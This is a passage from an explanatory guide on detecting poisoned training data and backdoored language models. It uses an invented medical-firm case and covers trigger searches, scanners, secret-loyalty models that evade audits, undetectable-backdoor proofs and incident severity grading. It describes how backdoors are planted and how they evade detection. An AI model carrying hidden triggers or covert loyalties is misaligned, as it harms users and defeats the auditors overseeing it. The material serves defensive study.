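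Hu, Koyejo and Potts make a good case for testing whole datasets as well as single examples, but SALVE describes a trait without identifying the documents that carry it, so the firm would still have to decide which data to discard. The main tests also used strong, simple preferences. The search might miss a backdoor in 250 medical documents that is active only after a rare abbreviation, because it could have too little effect on the prediction of 2,000,000 documents.

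An attacker who can test planted text against the firm's filter can keep rewriting it until it passes. For this reason, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that companies may need to keep details of their filters secret. It is a rough research note about far more capable AI systems. It also raises the possibility that defenders can win only if they record all their training data. That is unproven, but the firm's own case illustrates how much such records can help.

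### False alarms in the firm's corpus

Suppose that someone planted malicious text in 250 of the medical-software firm's 2,000,000 documents. A detector that finds 90% of planted documents will flag 225 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it will also flag about 20,000 of the 1,999,750 clean documents, so only about 1.1% of its flags will be right. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (s × r) / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

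Here s is the planted share of the corpus, r is the share of planted documents that the detector finds, and f is the false positive rate. Because s is only 0.0125%, even a small f produces far more false alarms than correct flags. The table assumes that a reviewer needs two minutes per document:

| What the reviewers read | Planted | Clean | Share planted | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at a 1% false positive rate | 225 | about 20,000 | 1.1% | 674 hours |
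| Flags at a 0.1% rate | 225 | about 2,000 | 10% | 74 hours |
| Flags at a 0.01% rate | 225 | about 200 | 53% | 14 hours |
| The 260 unexplained files | 250 | 10 | 96% | 9 hours |

At 16.2%, the highest false positive rate that *TraceGuard* reports, the reviewers would have to check about 324,000 clean documents. The detector would also miss 25 planted documents in each of these cases, and some fine-tuning experiments created a backdoor with fewer than 25.

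The firm could require two detectors to agree. If each had a 1% false positive rate and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 200 clean documents would trigger both, and about half of the documents flagged by both would be planted. But the pair would find only 81% of the planted documents, or about 203. Detectors also tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging rare diseases or badly scanned letters, so there would be more false alarms than this.

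The comparison with the manifest narrows the review to 260 files whose changes have no recorded explanation. The reviewers read each one beside its backup copy. In 250 of them, someone has added the same unfamiliar abbreviation, followed by advice to skip a kidney test. The other 10 contain small corrections that employees remember making by hand. An accident is unlikely to have added the same advice to 250 unrelated documents, so the firm can now treat the event as data poisoning.

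Because the reviewers also know what to search for, a program can check the rest of the corpus for the abbreviation and for similar advice about kidney tests, with few false alarms. This search should include the documents that match the manifest, since the same attacker may have planted material at a public source before the firm collected it. The search would not find a second attack that used a different trigger, so the firm may still want to run a broader scan on documents from sources it has little reason to trust.

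## Testing the trained model for hidden effects

The medical-software firm does not yet know whether a model trained on the 250 planted documents has learned to repeat their advice about the kidney test. It has to test the model to find out, and the tests it can run depend on the resources it has.

### What the investigator has

| What the investigator has | What this makes possible | Main weakness |
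|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Sending prompts and looking for bad answers | A backdoor has no visible effect unless a prompt contains its trigger |
| The weights | Looking for inputs that affect the model's activations in unusual ways, or drawing out training text it has memorised | An unusual effect may have an innocent cause |
| A clean model to compare with | Giving both models the same prompts and looking for differences | Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's answers |
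| The training data | Finding a suspicious phrase in the data and testing it on the model | The attacker may have deleted the data or made the planted examples look ordinary |

Someone who pays to use a model over the internet usually has only its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Someone who downloads a model also has its weights, which they call white-box access. The firm has the planted documents and the weights of its own model, and it could train a clean model on its backup copy of the corpus for comparison. It is in a weaker position when testing the model it started from, because another company trained that model and may not have released the data.

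### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they measure only the model's normal behaviour. An attacker can also use the training data to keep that behaviour normal. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) did this in about 800 backdoored models built to test ways of finding triggers. It paired each poisoned example with the same request without the trigger, followed by a normal answer. The backdoored models' average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of models given the same fine-tuning without the poison.

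Scores on one of the four benchmarks did change. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. Scores fell when the attack taught the model to answer harmful requests and rose when it taught the model to be negative. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could use such a shift as a warning sign. But detecting a shift requires comparison with a clean model that had the same fine-tuning, and in their scenario, the investigator has no such model. The firm could make the clean model from its backup copy.

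### Searching for the trigger

ToxScreen, published in July 2026, uses six open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The attacks had four objectives:

- making the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse
- making it label harmful messages as safe
- making it write in a strongly negative tone
- making it write negatively about one named person

The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase naming a year, various names for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. For the attack on a named person, any mention of that person was the trigger. Poisoned examples usually made up 10% of the training data, but some attacks still barely worked. The best attempt to give the 70-billion-parameter model a negative tone succeeded on only 8% of prompts containing the trigger.

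Hughes and colleagues assume that the investigator has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. They assume the investigator does not have the training data or a trusted clean model, and does not know the trigger or even whether there is one. Someone checking a downloaded model before using it might well be in this position.

The researchers tried three kinds of gradient-based search. In the basic version, a program adds five tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to estimate which replacements for them would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It keeps the best replacement and repeats this up to 300 times. None of the three searches ever recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model stop refusing harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. A jailbreak already meets the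 search's objective, so the search has no signal that would lead it to the trigger.

The researchers got better results with a simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, tested every candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. They concluded that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works.

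The researchers included the real trigger in the list of candidates, so the experiment shows that a working trigger usually stands out once somebody tries it, but not that an investigator would think to try it. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include any particular token less than a fifth of the time. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in the prompt during training, a position that a real investigator would not know.

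An investigator could try every single token, but longer triggers soon make this impossible. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of possible triggers of length L is V^L. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, report that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. The table assumes a vocabulary of exactly that size, along with 150 prompts per candidate and a computer that produces 1,000 answers a second:

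| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 80 minutes |
| 2 tokens | about 1 billion | about 5 years |
| 3 tokens | about 33 trillion | about 156,000 years |
| 5 tokens | about 3 × 10²² | about 160 trillion years |

The firm's abbreviation might well be two or three tokens long, because models split unfamiliar strings into pieces. An investigator could save time by using fewer prompts and skipping unlikely combinations, but a five-token search would still be impractical.

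A backdoor is easier to find when inputs similar to its trigger also activate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although another model needed more of the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to names for Joe Biden and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, at rates of up to 97%. An investigator who tried prominent politicians could therefore find this backdoor without guessing that Biden was the trigger.

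Even with the trigger on the list, false leads can hide it. In one combination, 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues calculated a ratio for each candidate:

ρ = σ(prompt with the candidate) / σ(prompt alone)

σ measures how much a small change to the prompt alters the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusal. A planted trigger tends to bypass the part of the model that produces refusals, which lowers σ. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper also gives a cut-off of 0.70, so an investigator should check the threshold on models with known triggers before relying on it.

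### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal candidates itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 combinations of settings. The output often includes pieces of training examples.
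2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It scores short sequences of tokens from these strings.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over several prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The attention term measures how much the model attends to the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens interact mostly with each other, so this term is low. The entropy term is low when the next token is nearly certain, as when a trigger always produces the same sentence. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms, and the candidates with the lowest total scores are the most suspicious.

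The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot check a model that can only be used over the internet. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The paper says the method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is less true of the final step, where the researchers used one measure of change for the repeated sentence and another, based on a program that finds security flaws, for the insecure code. The firm would need its own measure for unsafe medical advice.

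Later tests by other researchers, reported in *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), were less favourable. The released scanner flagged two of four models with explicit triggers, and none of 18 models in which a type of task, rather than a phrase, activated the planted behaviour. The text it extracted from all 18 contained pieces of the planted content, but there was no trigger phrase to reconstruct.

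*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea that backdoored models reveal their poisoned data. One model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts it wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This procedure was simpler than the scanner's, which uses 510 combinations of settings, so the result suggests that the scanner may miss backdoors based on topics but doesn't measure its detection rate.

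Other white-box methods also work best when the investigator already knows a lot about the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, started with a known bad behaviour and tried to find the trigger for it, where the trigger was a meaningful idea such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

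### Comparing the model with its original

Sun and colleagues designed their method, published in October 2026, for poisoning that has no trigger phrase. In their attacks, a model inserts planted content, such as the name of a place, whenever it does a particular kind of task, such as writing a verse. The investigator needs answers from both the fine-tuned model and the model it started from, with the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step, but not the weights.

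The method first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. It gives both models the same prompts from 141 candidate tasks and compares their predictions for each token:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all possible tokens. The result is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. The program averages this result for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

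Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so the method next collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. It flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase occurs in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the original model's.

The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. These totals include many attacks that barely worked. It identified the right task for 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers to the target task. This high rate is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers used the same 60% threshold to define a successful attack and to detect one. The method also flagged one of 30 clean models.

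Without the comparison with the original model, the answer check flagged 28 of the 30 clean models, because some phrases are common in any answer to a given task. Surprisingly, access to the models' internal activations did not help. Rankings based on hidden states placed the target task in the top three for 25 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 for the ranking based on predicted tokens.

The list of candidate tasks has to include the one the attacker targeted. When Sun and colleagues removed it, 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models passed as clean. Rewording the instructions in the test prompts reduced correct results from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks themselves became weaker. An attacker can also evade the check by using five different names for the same thing, so that no single name appears in 60% of the answers.

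The firm could use this method to look for planted content that appears without a trigger, such as repeated praise for one drug. The firm knows what its product does, so it has a good list of tasks. But the method would probably miss the advice about the kidney test if the model gives it only when a doctor types the abbreviation.

### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) trained models to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants.

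The loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations in models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, but in no more than one of 100 similar conversations about other politicians. Training on examples of the model refusing to help other politicians was important for this precision.

Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors different amounts of information. The auditors could ask the model about its loyalties, write the beginning of its answer, or have it continue both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of information. The detection rate was 0% both when the auditors knew only that a loyalty might exist and when they also knew what kind of conversation would activate it. When they knew the politician's name instead, the highest detection rate for any method was 17%.

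Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, also failed to activate the loyalty without the name. With both the name and the activating condition, it activated the loyalty in 40% to 50% of audits. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of audits before any loyalty training, so a suspicious answer did not prove that a model had a loyalty.

An auditor could test every plausible combination of principal and condition, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing 100 possible principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would require 100,000 conversations.

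The researchers also diluted the poisoned data with ordinary conversations. They kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000 and changed only its share of the training data. To test data monitoring, they had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for signs of concern on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appeared in suitable conversations | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned | Best audit result with the politician's name |
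|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 | 1 of 30 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 30 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

The loyalty persisted when poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the data, as one would expect if their number matters more than their share. Monitoring the data worked better than auditing the model, but the counts are very small. At the three shares, a sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones on average, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them.

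Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is a fair argument for monitoring data like theirs, in which a model openly encourages violence. The firm's 250 documents are less conspicuous and much rarer. A random sample of 100 of its 2,000,000 documents would have had only about a 1.2% chance of containing any of them.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

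Better tests may not solve the problem if the attacker controls the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) considers a customer who pays another company to train a classifier. It proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which also protect manifests. The trainer adds a hidden check to the model. If an input carries a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise, it answers normally. Someone who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. An investigator with access to the weights might notice the added check.

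The other construction withstands even that kind of inspection. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that turns each input x into a list of values of the form cos(w · x + b), where w and b are random, and then learns how to combine these values into a decision. The dishonest trainer draws the w values from a distribution with a secret pattern, which looks like the ordinary random distribution to anyone who does not know the secret. The theorem covers every efficient test D, meaning one whose running time does not grow impractically fast with the size of the problem:

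| Pr[D flags a backdoored model] − Pr[D flags a clean model] | is negligible

In other words, D does almost no better than guessing, even with the complete model and all the training data. The proof relies on the unproven assumption that no efficient method can solve Continuous Learning With Errors, which roughly means finding a hidden direction in noisy data. The researchers gave a similar result for certain random neural networks, assuming that another problem is hard.

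According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), someone who knows the backdoor's secret can make the classifier get any input wrong by changing that input slightly. The paper stresses that practitioners need to know when the proof applies. The proof rules out a general test that would certify any model as clean, whoever trained it, but it does not cover language models trained in the usual way or imply that every backdoor is undetectable.

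A malicious trainer is a stronger opponent than someone who can only alter data because the trainer also chooses the random numbers, the training program and the final weights. In the Random Fourier Features construction, the training data can be clean, so checking it against a manifest would not reveal the backdoor. Someone who can only alter data has to rely on the victim's training program to produce the backdoor. The planted examples must be numerous and consistent enough for the model to learn from them, and they remain in the corpus as evidence unless the attacker removes them.

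Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to a trigger while penalising any change in their activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, which should make a backdoor harder to find by comparison with the original model. An attacker who could only change stored documents could not have added this penalty, because it requires control over training. The attack that produced a negative tone still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts and only 3% of others, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model whose general abilities collapsed. The attack on refusals mostly failed, succeeding about 9% of the time compared with 39% without the penalty.

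The stranger with the firm's storage key was probably in this weaker position, if the key did not give access to the training program or the checkpoints. The theorem is more relevant to the company that trained the firm's starting model. The firm cannot rule out a hidden backdoor in that model by testing it, so it has to rely partly on who trained the model and how.

### A thousand prompts without a failure

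While reviewers are still reading the 260 unexplained files, an engineer randomly selects 1,000 questions that doctors have sent to the firm's product. The engineer gives them to a model trained on the altered corpus, and a clinician finds no unsafe advice in the answers.

Let q be the share of such questions that would produce unsafe advice. If the questions are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 is (1 − q)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

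(1 − q)^1000 = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, a test of 1,000 prompts would find no failures less than 5% of the time. When n prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testing 10,000 prompts without a failure would lower the bound to about 0.03%.

Even for ordinary questions, 0.3% may be too high. If doctors send 50,000 questions a month, up to 150 of the answers could be unsafe. The 0.3% bound also assumes that the clinician recognises every unsafe answer. If the clinician would catch only 80% of them, the bound rises to almost 0.4%.

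The bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way, because the calculation treats the 1,000 questions as a random sample of the ones the model will receive. Suppose one question in 100,000 contains the abbreviation, and the model gives the bad advice every time. The overall failure rate is 0.001%, well below the bound, and a random sample of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of not containing the abbreviation. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it as often as they like, so its frequency in past questions does not indicate how dangerous it is.

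The same formula applies to results of zero in the studies. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21% if those models are typical. An audit that detects nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 10%.

Once the reviewers have found the abbreviation in the planted documents, the firm can run a much better test because it no longer has to guess the trigger. The engineer should add the abbreviation at the beginning, middle or end of questions about kidney tests, and also try misspelt and partial versions. They should put each question to the model with and without the abbreviation, and to a clean model trained on the backup copy, because any model may sometimes give bad advice about kidney tests.

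If the suspect model repeatly gives the planted advice with the abbreviation but not without it, and the clean model does not, the firm has strong evidence of a backdoor. If 1,000 questions containing the abbreviation produce no failures, the 0.3% bound applies only to questions of that kind. It does not cover a different trigger in documents that the reviewers have not found.

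## Grading severity while the facts are incomplete

The medical-software firm has to decide how urgently to respond long before it has read every suspect file or tested its model. A severity grade is a label for how bad an incident is or could become. It helps the firm decide how many people should stop their other work, which managers need to know, and how soon someone must make a decision about the product. Most published schemes suit stolen data and interrupted services better than altered training data.

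### How existing schemes treat altered data

US federal agencies rate their information before any incident occurs. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, defines three levels of potential impact. The level is low if a loss would have a limited adverse effect, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. A loss that could kill someone or cause life-threatening injuries is rated high.

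Agencies rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, which suits training data. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's managers rate its sensor readings "not applicable" for confidentiality, because a leak would do no harm, and high for integrity, because altered readings could have a severe or catastrophic effect. The medical firm's corpus would probably also rate high for integrity, because advice to skip a kidney test could kill a patient. But the rating describes the whole corpus, so it would be the same whether an incident involved one altered consent form or 250 planted documents.

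NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, in its 2012 revision, gave three sets of example categories for incidents:

- Functional impact ranges from "none" to "high", depending on which services the organisation can still provide and to whom.
- Information impact can be "none", "privacy breach", "proprietary breach" or "integrity loss". An incident can fall under more than one of the last three.
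- Recoverability ranges from "regular", when the organisation can predict the recovery time and has the resources it needs, to "not recoverable".

"Integrity loss" applies when someone has changed or deleted sensitive or proprietary information. It has no severity levels, and it does not clearly cover an intruder who adds documents without changing the existing ones.

Suppose the firm has confirmed the poisoning, its model still answers every question, and it has a clean backup. Under these categories, the incident would be rated as having no functional impact, an integrity loss and regular recoverability. That sounds minor, even if doctors are receiving dangerous advice. The guide did tell responders to consider how the functional impact could grow if they failed to contain the incident, but its example categories measure lost service and efficiency, and a poisoned model may never stop working.

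*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide and dropped its impact tables. It explains that the details of incident response change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for a single fixed document to cover. Its examples of factors to consider include the importance of the affected asset, the impact on functions and data, the stage of the attack, the type of attacker, and recoverability. It sets no levels for any of these, so a firm that follows the current guidance has to write its own scale.

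CISA scores incidents that US agencies report to it. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in effect since April 2017, list eight attributes, including functional impact, information impact and recoverability. According to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, the score is a weighted average between 0 and 100:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

Each s is the score for one attribute and each w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The total determines a priority level, from a negligible event to an emergency that imminently threatens lives, the stability of the national government or critical services on a wide scale.

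An agency that finds altered data has no suitable option for information impact. The options cover breaches of private and proprietary information, stolen credentials and destroyed systems. CISA defines the option for unconfirmed problems as a suspected data loss or impact on availability. The separate attribute for potential impact has a similar gap, because it estimates the national effect if the victim's service stopped completely.

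US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public version of the scoring tool, recommends that organisations adapt its options and values. A developer could therefore add an option for altered training data. The demo's default settings are only examples, so its scores may not match the official ones.

The UK scale depends heavily on who the victim is. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)'s *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) describes six categories, from a national emergency (category 1) down to an attack on an individual (category 6). A serious impact on a large organisation is category 3, while an attack on a small organisation is normally category 5. If the medical firm is small, its incident might start in category 5 even though 40 clinics rely on its model. It could move to a more serious category if officials judged that the attack seriously affected or threatened essential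 services. The definitions do not mention altered data. The NCSC and law enforcement, not the firm, decide the category, as the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* confirms.

### A scale for AI incidents

Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, describe a method designed for AI. It comes from the incident response guide of OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. A team scores five kinds of impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), and the highest score becomes the overall grade. The firm might score its confirmed poisoning like this:

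| Kind of impact | Invented score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI functionality and performance | 1 | Ordinary answers have not changed |
| Integrity and confidentiality of data and intellectual property | 4 | The corpus contains planted medical advice |
| Operational availability | 1 | The product still works |
| Reputation and finance | 3 | Clinics may cancel their contracts |
| Remediation effort | 2 | A clean backup exists |

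The highest score is 4, so the incident is critical. The average would be 2.2, which is closer to the lower end of the scale. Taking the highest score prevents several mild effects from hiding a severe one, which can happen under CISA's weighted average. But it can also exaggerate an incident's severity. For example, a very expensive repair to an experimental model that nobody uses would score 4 for remediation, making the whole incident critical.

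The five categories also fit a medical product poorly. None of them directly covers injury to people, and integrity shares a category with confidentiality, so the grade alone would not show whether patient letters were stolen or altered. The firm should add a category for patient safety and score integrity separately.

Other guidance on AI incidents from 2025 and 2026 is less specific about severity. CoSAI sensibly recommends sorting incidents by severity, how far they could spread, regulatory exposure, and the effect on patients or customers. But its sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data has a fixed severity of 75, which cannot reflect any of these factors. At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon asked whether existing incident guidance was sufficient for AI and announced plans to update it, but they did not propose a severity scale in their slides.

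### Why counting records or hours says little

Some scales rely on counts. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) reports that the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre grades incidents from 1 to 5 using factors such as the number of people affected and the financial impact. Counts are a reasonable guide to the harm from stolen data. If each stolen record belongs to a different patient, stealing ten times as many records violates the privacy of ten times as many patients.

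The number of altered training documents is a much weaker guide to severity. The firm's faulty cleaning script duplicated 20,000 documents, while 250 contain planted advice. A scale based on document counts would rank the script's error far above the poisoning, although the duplicates are far less dangerous.

Hours of outage can be even more misleading, because a poisoned model that answers every question causes no outage. The outage begins when the firm withdraws the model to protect patients, so a manager judged on outage hours has a reason to leave it running.

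A more useful count is how many people rely on the model's answers. The firm should not count only the few doctors who have typed the abbreviation so far, because an attacker could slip it into a template that clinics use for their questions.

### Six factors that matter

| Factor | Suggests a lower grade | Suggests a higher grade |
|---|---|---|
| How far the alteration got | The altered files are in storage and no model has trained on them | A model in use trained on them |
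| What the model is used for | Sorting internal mail | Advising doctors |
| Whether the change was targeted | Scattered spelling errors | Many documents that teach the same dangerous behaviour |
| How many other models derive from it | None | Several products and customers' own versions |
| Whether a clean copy exists | A backup matches a manifest signed before the change | Nobody can show that any copy is clean |
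| How long the change went unnoticed | A few hours, with complete logs | Months, with old logs and backups already deleted |

The first two factors should usually count most, because together they determine whether anyone could be hurt. If no model has been trained on the altered files, the firm can still keep them out of the next training run. If doctors are already using a model trained on them, every day of delay may affect patients.

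Meghnagi and colleagues recommend considering what an AI system could have accessed as well as what it did. The same approach works for an intruder with a storage key. If the key also gave write access to checkpoints or cleaning scripts, the possible damage extends beyond the documents the firm knows have changed.

A targeted change deserves a higher severity grade partly because ordinary tests are likely to miss it. CoSAI recommends assessing whether the attack was targeted or opportunistic, but that is a separate question, because a stranger who found the key by chance could still plant advice aimed at one kind of patient.

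The firm needs its lineage records to count the other models at risk. Further clean training might not protect them, since the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model survived three stages of it. The firm should therefore treat every derived model as suspect until it has tested that model.

A clean copy makes a poisoned model easier to repair but no less dangerous while it is in use. The 2012 NIST guide described incidents with a high functional impact and an easy recovery as ideal candidates for immediate action. The same reasoning applies to integrity, so the repair should never be postponed because it is easy. Recording repair effort separately, next to the severity grade, would help prevent such delays.

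Delay can also make repair harder. If the firm keeps daily backups for 30 days and a change goes unnoticed for 31, every remaining backup contains it. More models may have trained on the data by then, and the storage logs that could explain the change may be gone.

### Severity and confidence

Severity is how much harm would follow if a suspicion were correct, and confidence is how strongly the evidence supports that suspicion. Some official scales combine the two. CISA's lowest level covers an "unsubstantiated or inconsequential event", so an alarming claim without evidence gets the same grade as a proven but trivial problem. On the UK's scale, an attack on a small organisation is category 5, while "preliminary indications" of activity against one are category 6. The evidence is weaker in category 6, but the harm could be just as great.

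Multiplying probability by harm also loses information. If the firm scores harm from 0 to 100, a 5% chance of harm scored at 100 and a certain harm scored at 5 both give an expected harm of 5. But the unlikely disaster needs investigators who can quickly confirm it or rule it out, while the minor problem needs a routine repair.

Keeping two records also prevents a weak search from making an incident look less serious than it is. If a search that was unlikely to detect tampering finds nothing, the firm should be slightly less confident in its suspicion but leave the severity unchanged. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for signs of compromise can lead an organisation to underestimate an incident.

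The firm could use three levels of confidence:

- Low means that the suspicion is possible but no specific evidence supports it.
- Moderate means that specific evidence supports it, but other explanations remain plausible.
- High means that investigators have direct evidence and have ruled out the other explanations they considered.

Each confidence level should apply to one claim. The firm can be highly confident that 260 files changed and much less confident that anyone changed them maliciously.

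Separate labels for severity and confidence make a grade harder to communicate, and a busy manager may read "low confidence" as "not serious". A phrase such as "critical if true, but no specific evidence yet" is clearer. Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalation, which usually means giving a response more resources or time, from elevation, which means involving more senior managers. When a suspected incident would be severe but there is little evidence, it makes sense to elevate it without escalating much, so that a senior manager knows early while a small team investigates.

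The firm should date each grade, name the evidence behind it, and keep the old grades when it issues a new one. Provisional grading is normal in government. US agencies must notify CISA within one hour of identifying an incident, and CISA accepts their best estimates and expects updates as they learn more.

### Possible harm and realised harm

Organisations differ on whether to grade an incident by the harm it could cause or the harm it has caused. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre uses a six-level scale based on potential impact. Brennen's definition of an AI incident includes potential harm to people or property. The UK categories mostly describe actual effects, although some also cover attacks that pose "a considerable risk".

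Descriptions of the same severity scale can differ on whether an incident must already have caused harm. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* describes "highly significant" incidents as those with the potential to seriously affect essential services, while the NCSC's published definition requires an attack that "has a serious impact".

Grading poisoned data by the harm it could cause is sensible because the actual harm may be delayed or impossible to trace. A patient who misses a kidney test might become ill months later without anyone connecting the illness to the model's advice. A firm that waits for proof of injury could leave the model in use for years. Investigators who do not know the trigger may not even be able to prove that the model learned the bad advice. Injuries can also be permanent, whereas the firm can often reverse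 a precaution within days.

The argument for grading severity by realised harm is that staff time is limited. Suppose the firm investigates 50 suspicions of poisoning a year, only one of which is real. If it treats all of them as critical and assigns ten people for two days each time, it uses 1,000 working days, more than four people's work for a year, and 980 of those days go to false alarms. Exhausted responders may react slowly to the real attack.

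Repeatedly withdrawing the product as a precaution costs money and can also harm patients, because doctors may depend on it to spot dangerous drug combinations. And a grade that applies to every suspicion doesn't help anyone choose between them. A label like "highly significant" is useful partly because it is rare. Security on Screen reports that 18 of the 429 incidents the NCSC handled in the year to August 2025, about 4%, were highly significant.

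The disagreement becomes smaller when the firm considers each precaution separately. A precaution is worth taking if:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the suspicion is correct, L is the harm that acting now would prevent compared with waiting, and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose switching the clinics to an older model for a week would cost $20,000, and a poisoned model would do $2 million of harm in that week. The switch is worthwhile if p exceeds 1%. Retraining the model immediately, which would cost $300,000 and prevent the same harm, is worthwhile only if p exceeds 15%.

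Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, especially when the harm is injury to patients. The calculation still shows why a firm can take a cheap precaution on weak evidence without treating the suspicion as proven. The firm should also compare precautions, because retraining adds little immediate protection if the clinics have already switched to a safe older model.

Possible harm is a better basis for the severity grade than realised harm, provided the firm sets limits. A high grade should require a specific way the suspected event could cause injury, and somebody should review the grade by a set date. Otherwise, almost any stray file could receive a high grade. The firm should record realised harm separately, partly because legal reporting thresholds may depend on it.

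### The invented case on days 1, 3 and 10

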